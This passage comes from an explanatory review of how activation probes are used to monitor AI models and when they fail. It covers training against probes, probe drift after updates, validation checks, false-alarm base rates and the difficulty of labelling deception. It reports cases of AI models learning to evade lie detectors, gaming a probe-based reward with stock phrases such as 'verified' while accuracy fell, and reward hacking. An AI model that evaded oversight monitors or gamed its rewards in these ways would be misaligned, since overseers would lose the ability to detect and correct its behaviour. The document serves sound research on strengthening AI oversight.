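It also leaves open whether a probe would catch the trained model's own lapses. The held-out examples came from BeaverTails, so the trained models had not written them. A model might represent harm clearly when it reads someone else's text and less clearly when it writes harmful text itself. The test closest to real use had honesty prompts that put the model under pressure. A fresh probe was already weak on these prompts with the original Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.73, and training lowered that only slightly, to 0.72 or 0.69.

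In one example, a fresh probe was applied to a harmless dessert recipe from a trained model and gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The study takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the probe could just as well be responding to the keyword alone, as earlier probes did when they flagged innocent questions.

Fitting a fresh probe also requires labelled examples, which an overseer may not have. 50 steps is also a short time for a model to adapt. When the researchers fitted new probes at every step, some later layers became harder to probe.

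### Reading the reward from a separate copy

The frozen probes failed because training could change the activations they read. Developers can prevent this by running the trained model's text through an unchanged copy of the original model and applying the probe to that copy's activations instead. The trained model can then affect its score only through what it writes.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma 3 12B. Attention probes find factual claims in the model's answers and estimate whether each is false. When a probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes read the unchanged copy and rate the retraction or correction. The reward for reinforcement learning is this rating multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

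The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into answers as the model wrote them, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and insertions, the untrained model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, so about half of the full system's reduction didn't require training against a probe.

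Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had gamed the reward. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the copy's. A separate grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, counted the hallucinations, but Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so the count could miss errors that Gemini tends to overlook. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, but say that further optimisation could change this.

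The method is attractive because it is cheap. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini grade the same material would have cost an estimated $344,000.

Running the probe on a separate copy of the model does not help if the model can write text that exploits a shortcut in the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, trained a half-billion-parameter model on a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. A linear probe told correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. They then trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward, computing the score on a reference copy that they periodically replaced with the latest version of the model.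 Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, shows that the probe had been rewarding stock phrases that suggest careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or "verified". Eventually every attempt contained at least three of them, compared with 15% of attempts under ordinary training. These phrases were correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data, but had almost no relation to correctness after the model was trained against the probe. The probe's reliance on them therefore did little harm when it was only used to choose between finished attempts, but ruined the model when it was used for training.

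Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by a check of the actual answer. But overseers would mostly want to train on a probe when they have no such check. Their model was also tiny, and the project differs from that of Prasad and colleagues in too many ways to show why only one of the rewards held up.

### The dispute over training on internals

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 post with that title. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes an earlier version of the objection, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Experiments partly support this worry. Cundy and Gleave (2025)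 found that training with a lie detector can teach a model either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

Much of the case against training on a model's activations is that developers lose a held-out test. Developers who train only on behaviour can check the activations afterwards for problems that the training missed. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or its activations may have become misleading, and they can no longer use the activations to tell which.

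Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends studying the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and sees no reason in principle to allow behaviour as a proxy but forbid activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it detects that it is being watched. He also expects models to learn whatever is easiest during training, so a probe only needs to be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn. The hallucination results fit this view.

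Nanda was more worried about refitted probes than frozen ones. He guessed that refitting would work better as training but would push the model towards representations that no probe can easily read. He thought that after training against a frozen probe, a new probe would probably still work. The 2026 study supports his guesses that refitting is more effective and that frozen training leaves the property readable. It found little of the damage he feared from refitting, but its runs were short, and he expects the damage to come with continued training.

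Commenters on Nanda's post objected that the burden of proof would fall on the wrong side, because companies would adopt a useful training method unless someone had already shown that it obscures the model's internals. Nanda replied that interpretability covers many tools, so others might still work after linear probes had failed. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the final test. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, goes further in *intentional design*, which argues for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data.

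The 2026 study is good evidence against the claim that such training always fails or always blinds the overseer, but it does not answer the argument for a held-out test. The researchers could tell that refitting had worked because they could measure harmful answers without a probe. People who want to forbid the technique mainly worry about hidden motives, for which no such measurement exists. If a deception probe stops firing after a model is trained against it, and nothing else can detect the deception, the overseer learns very little, because a frozen probe also stopped firing in the study.

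### Drift without any pressure on the probe

Training that has nothing to do with a probe can also make it unreliable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information had not disappeared. The researchers ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c to bring them close to the old ones. This restored the probes in all nine cases and required no labels. The corrected probe is still linear, because

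w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

so the map amounts to a new list of weights and a new constant. A map limited to rotations recovered only about half of the loss.

Fine-tuning a finished model has similar but less uniform effects. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made old probes less accurate and that retraining them recovered most of the loss. Safety training left a probe for refusal comparatively stable, while privacy training did the most damage to probes for private information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that old probes deteriorated after the model learned to refuse more requests. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused no comparable drop by itself.

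Other results are more reassuring. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe lost only 0.029 in AUROC after the model went through 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Tsatsos took harmfulness probes from four base models, applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those base models, and judged from their AUROC that the probes were reusable.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) set a threshold for 5% false positives on one version of a model and kept it through later updates. The probe still ranked prompts well, but the threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate. The drift was smaller when the starting model had already been post-trained than when it was a base model. Tsatsos's probes show the same difference between ranking and threshold performance,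 since at their default threshold they flagged more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the reasoning models. An overseer who checks only the AUROC after an update would miss the change in false positives.

Comparing the old and new directions doesn't reveal the problem either. In Tsatsos's experiments, the angle between two models' directions for harmfulness poorly predicted whether the old probe still worked.

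## Checks to make before relying on a probe

Most of the failures described so far can occur even when a probe scores well on held-out examples. Builders can test for many of them before using the probe, usually by refitting it or running more text through the model. They need several tests because a probe can pass one and fail another.

### Shuffled labels and larger probes

The builder can test for memorisation by randomly shuffling the labels among the texts and repeating the whole fitting procedure on the same activations. The shuffled labels have no relation to the activations, so a probe can fit them only by memorising. This test resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task but is simpler, and it works with any labelled dataset.

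Accuracy on the shuffled training labels shows how much the probe can memorise. By Cover's theorem, this accuracy will usually be 100% until there are about twice as many texts as weights, so the check is informative only for datasets larger than this.

In a small study, the best probe's accuracy on held-out texts can be well above 50% even when there is nothing to find. Suppose a builder fits a probe at each of 30 layers and keeps the one that does best on 40 held-out texts. A probe that guesses gets at least 26 of the 40 right about 4% of the time. If the layers were independent, the best of 30 guessing probes would reach 65% in about seven studies out of ten. The builder can measure this effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If there were nothing to find, the score on the true labels would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of beating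 the scores from all of 99 shuffles.

How the builder shuffles the labels also matters. Suppose a dataset contains five versions of each of 300 scenarios, all five versions have the same label, and they are split between the training and test data. A probe can then do well on the test data by recognising the scenario. Shuffling labels text by text hides this problem because it gives different labels to versions of the same scenario. If the builder instead gives all five versions the same random label, test accuracy rises above 50% and reveals the overlap.

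Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They trained neural network probes of increasing size to predict the share of a task's time that remained, using either the true values or shuffled ones. The gap in performance between probes trained on true and shuffled values stayed large even for high-capacity probes, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for their results.

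But the sweep could not show which feature the probes had learned. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the same images. The robot in the recording was still moving the pear, so it was making no progress on the new task. The probe's output hardly changed, probably because the probe relied on the images alone. Shuffling labels cannot detect this kind of shortcut, because the images do predict progress in the training data.

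To remove the shortcut, Bhardwaj and colleagues added examples with changed instructions, labelled them as showing no progress and trained a new probe on a later layer. The new probe responded to the instruction but accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary examples. However, progress was already harder to read from the later layer, and the new labels were approximate because nobody had run the robot on the changed tasks. It is therefore unclear how much removing the shortcut itself worsened the probe's performance.

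### Baselines that use only the text

Changing one input is a good test when the builder already suspects a particular shortcut. A classifier trained on the text alone can reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of. The probe may have learned nothing beyond wording if this classifier does nearly as well on the same test data, as Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifier did for malicious requests. The classifier should read everything that influenced the activations, including the system prompt, or it will miss shortcuts such as an instruction to deceive.

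*Before the Choice* shows why chance is often too weak a baseline for a probe. A language model chose between two routes through a network of labelled points described in text, and the study used a probe to test whether the model also represented the route it rejected. The probe had to identify a point on the rejected route from six candidates in both of two related puzzles. Guessing succeeds in about 2.8% of pairs, and the probe succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. A probe that reached 15% would have been far above chance but still worse than this baseline, which didn't use the activations.

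The study also trained probes on targets permuted between groups of puzzles, a form of label shuffling. The best of these also scored 2.0%, so training on the true targets gave the probe no advantage.

The strength of the text classifier affects what its score means. A word-counting classifier misses shortcuts that depend on combinations of words or on the meaning of a passage. A language model would find more of these shortcuts, but it might also detect the intended property. A high score from a language model therefore doesn't prove that the probe relies on a shortcut, but it is a reason to consider using the language model as the monitor.

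### Random directions

Builders can also compare the probe's direction with random ones. In Anthropic's work on defection probes, the best of 1,000 random directions did almost as well as the probe, which is unusual. Suppose, as an idealised case, that activations have 4,096 dimensions and vary equally in every direction within each class, and that the class means are four standard deviations apart. The best direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. The best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.56, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one.

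The builder can extend the comparison from single directions to small sets of them by projecting the activations onto, say, 50 random directions and fitting a new probe to the resulting 50 numbers. In the idealised case, this lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to about 0.62. If the AUROC barely falls on real activations, the difference between the classes is large compared with the other variation.

If random directions also do well on a test set, the test set is too easy to show much about the probe. Comparing the probe with random directions cannot show whether the prominent difference between deceptive and honest texts is the intended one. For example, if all the deceptive texts were in capital letters, random directions might do well for that reason alone. A probe can also rely on a shortcut too subtle for random directions to detect.

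### Holding out whole types of scenario

A more demanding test leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for five factors that affect how much people blame someone, such as whether the person acted intentionally and whether they could have foreseen the outcome. One set of test stories covered eight types of scenario. For each type, the researchers trained probes on the other seven and tested them on that one. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, because the stories existed in both languages and the training data might otherwise have included a translation of a test story.

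Their stories also include characters whose labels differ within the same story. In one, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are in one of the two possible target buildings. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building. The label for foreknowledge is negative for the general and positive for the platoon leader, so a probe cannot get both right by recognising the story. It might still rely on rank if the higher-ranking characters in the training stories were usually the ones who did not know.

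Holding out whole story types from training detects shortcuts tied to a particular topic or plot, but not ones that all the types share. Yu and colleagues varied the wording and randomised names and genders, but they built the stories from only 11 templates, so their own writing habits could appear in both training and test data. They split a second set of stories, based on real Reddit posts, at random, which is a weaker test for shortcuts.

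An oversight probe can be checked by leaving a whole kind of deception or attack, or a whole source of data, out of training and then testing the probe on it, as Fomin did with malicious prompts. The drop in score is a fair guide to performance on a new kind only if that kind differs from the existing ones about as much as they differ from one another.

### Positive controls

The checks so far guard against trusting a probe too much. Builders can also trust a probe too little, because one that finds nothing may have had too little data. A positive control tests for this by giving the same kind of probe something it should be able to detect.

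In a later experiment in *Before the Choice*, the control task was to identify which of 12 candidate points came first on the model's chosen route. The puzzle's text named this point, and guessing would be right 8% of the time. The study required an accuracy of at least 0.80 on this control before interpreting the main result, which concerned which of two paths on the rejected route led to a reward. In the first attempt, accuracy on the control was only 0.399. The probe's score of 0.479 on the main question, where guessing gives 0.5, therefore couldn't be taken as evidence that the model did not represent the rejected route.

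In a follow-up, accuracy on the control mentioned at the start rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the number of training puzzles grew from about 218 to 852, and it was still rising at that point. A builder who had stopped at 218 would have blamed the model for a failure caused by too little data. With more puzzles, and with the layer selected using the control, accuracy reached 0.886 on new groups of puzzles. Accuracy on a second control, the continuation of the chosen route, reached 0.756. The probe scored 0.521 on the rejected route, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557. This result is more informative than the first one, but a small effect is still possible, and a probe that passes both controls may still be too weak for a harder target.

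Unlike a plain linear probe, the probe in this study compared the model's activation with a separate vector for each candidate, so the sample sizes do not apply to a linear probe with a yes-or-no output. On simpler questions, such as which route the model chose, linear probes in the same study were 97% to 100% accurate.

The study also had to correct its chance level. The puzzles came in pairs with opposite right answers, and the original plan put the chance of guessing both correctly at 25%. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles will get both right half the time by chance. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. The study instead scored each puzzle separately against a chance level of 50%. A builder can find mistakes like this by running the whole analysis on data that contain no signal.

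Positive controls remain useful after deployment. If a deception monitor raises no alarms for a month, the model may have been honest or the monitor may have stopped working. The overseer can test the monitor by inserting known cases of deception, such as transcripts from a model organism, but these may be easier to detect than real ones.

### Removing the direction

Causal checks test whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. The builder removes the direction from the activations while the model runs, replacing each activation h with

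h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, w, the builder can remove the component of each activation along w, so that every activation has the same score, b. If the behaviour changes, the model was using something along that direction. Steering instead adds or subtracts a multiple of w to see whether the behaviour changes. It can show that pushing along the direction can change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on the direction.

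A probe can detect a behaviour perfectly and steer it, yet fail the removal test. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, which are (1, 1) when the model is about to refuse a request and (0, 0) otherwise. Later layers read only the first number and produce a refusal if it is above 0.5. The second number represents a formal tone that accompanies refusals. A probe trained on texts with an exaggerated tone might have weights w = (1, 3).

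| Test | Result for a refusal at (1, 1) | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Score of 4, compared with 0 for other texts | Not applicable |
| Steering (subtract w once) | Activation becomes (0, −2) | No |
| Removal of the direction | Activation becomes (0.6, −0.2) | Yes |

Most of the probe's weight is on tone, so removing its direction removes most of the information about tone. Enough of the first number remains for the model to refuse. Subtracting w changes the behaviour only because w also has a small component along the direction that the behaviour depends on.

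A removal test can fail even when the probe reads information the model uses, because the model may store the same information in several places, or later layers may reconstruct what the builder removed. A change in behaviour can also be misleading, because large interventions can disrupt a model whatever their direction.

Yu and colleagues tested whether pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changed how much responsibility or blame the model assigned. To control for the disruption that any push might cause, they compared each direction with a random one and with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels, using pushes of the same size at the same layer and token. They also subtracted the parts of each direction that overlapped with the directions for the other factors. They report that the effects on the models' judgments agreed with theories of how people assign blame.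 This is evidence that the directions can influence the judgments. It doesn't show that the judgments depend on the directions, because they only added directions and did not remove them.

A probe can be a useful monitor without passing a causal check. Bhardwaj and colleagues used probes to estimate how much of a robot's task remained. When they shifted activations at one layer to indicate more progress, the readings from probes on later layers did not change, and the robot did not switch to actions from a later stage. The test was small, with five demonstrations and five shifts in each. The probe's estimates still helped to detect when the robot was failing. For example, if a task usually takes 100 steps, about 40% of the time should remain at step 60, so if the probe estimates 70%, the robot has probably stalled. The researchers found this method competitive with existing detectors, even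 though it needed no examples of failure.

A probe can rely on a by-product of a behaviour as long as the two occur together. They may stop doing so when the data change or the model is trained further, so a failed causal check is a reason to test the probe more widely and more often. A passed check offers some protection against shortcuts, but only for the behaviour tested. For example, a direction that makes a model lie when instructed may play no part when the model lies without being told to.

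### Thresholds and base rates

A probe that passes all these checks can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes a million steps, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90% of harmful steps with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are true. The next table keeps the share of harmful steps caught at 90%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower it.

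| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms that people have to review. If it checks the 10,089 alarms in the first row, and it also catches 90% of harmful steps and flags 1% of harmless ones, 81 true and about 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If both tend to flag the same harmless steps, many more false alarms will remain.

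Showing that a probe's false-positive rate is very low takes a lot of data. If a probe flags none of n harmless examples, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A builder therefore needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

An overseer can estimate the false-positive rate without 30,000 labels. When harmful steps are as rare as 1 in 10,000, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of ordinary traffic that the probe flags is close to its false-positive rate. In the example above, the probe flags 1.009% of all steps, and its true false-positive rate is 1%. The overseer can therefore set the threshold on recent traffic and repeat the measurement after every model update. The approximation gets worse at stricter thresholds, because true alarms make up a larger share of the flagged steps.

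The share of harmful cases that a probe catches is much harder to measure, because it requires known harmful cases. If a probe catches 90 of 100 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 83% to 94%, even if those 100 are typical of the harm that will occur.

How common the behaviour is matters as much as the probe's error rates. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The company reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and says that its probes can detect it in real time. Suppose such a monitor caught 90% of the sessions with reward hacking and flagged 9% of safe ones. If fewer than 1 in 11 sessions involved reward hacking, most of the flagged sessions would be safe.

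These rates are invented, but they show how the value of an alarm depends on the number of bad sessions.

| Bad sessions among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| 1 | about 1 | 900 | 0.1% |

Such a monitor could help examine training runs in which reward hacking is common. In ordinary use, where reward hacking may be rare, most alarms would be false, so a second check would be necessary.

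False alarm rates from different monitors are comparable only if they refer to the same unit. The 9% is a rate per session, while the 1% in the first example is a rate per step. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a safe session of nine steps has an 8.6% chance of at least one false alarm. A safe session of 100 steps has a 63% chance, so a low rate per step can still mean that most long sessions trigger an alarm.

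### Labels for deception

Nearly all these checks assume that the test labels are correct. Evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

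Deception is hard to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends, not only on whether its statement is false. For example, in some of the responses labelled as sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' dataset, the model may have changed its mind. If a probe gives such a response a low score, either the probe or the label could be wrong.

Even a few wrong labels matter at strict thresholds. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive texts and flags 0.1% of honest ones, but 1% of the test texts labelled honest are really deceptive. The measured false-positive rate is then

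0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 1.0%

This is ten times the true rate, so a builder might reject a good probe or choose an unnecessarily strict threshold. Random errors like these usually make a good probe look worse than it is. A bad probe can look better than it is when the errors are systematic, as with the human simulator, and more test data with the same mistakes will not reveal the problem.

Model organisms and instructed lies help because researchers know what the model was trained or told to do, but neither necessarily resembles deception that arises without anyone intending it. A probe's builder can reasonably claim that it detects the kinds of deception in its tests, at a measured rate of false alarms, but not that it detects deception in general, because the labels needed to support that claim do not yet exist.

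The table matches each check to the failure it can detect, and includes a separate check for over-optimisation.

| Check | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels and a sweep of probe sizes | Memorisation, and luck in choosing a layer | Shortcuts |
| Changing one input | A suspected shortcut | Shortcuts nobody suspects |
| Classifier on the text alone | Shortcuts based on wording | Shortcuts too complex for that classifier |
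| Random directions and projections | A test set that is too easy | Whether the prominent feature is the intended one |
| Whole scenario types held out | Shortcuts tied to a topic or source | Shortcuts that all the types share |
| Positive control | A probe that is too weak or has too little data | Weakness on targets harder than the control |
| Removing the direction | A shortcut through a by-product of the behaviour | Other causes of the same behaviour |
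| Threshold set on real traffic | Too many false alarms | Harmful cases that the probe does not catch |
| Measuring behaviour without the probe after training | Over-optimisation | Behaviour that nobody can measure independently |
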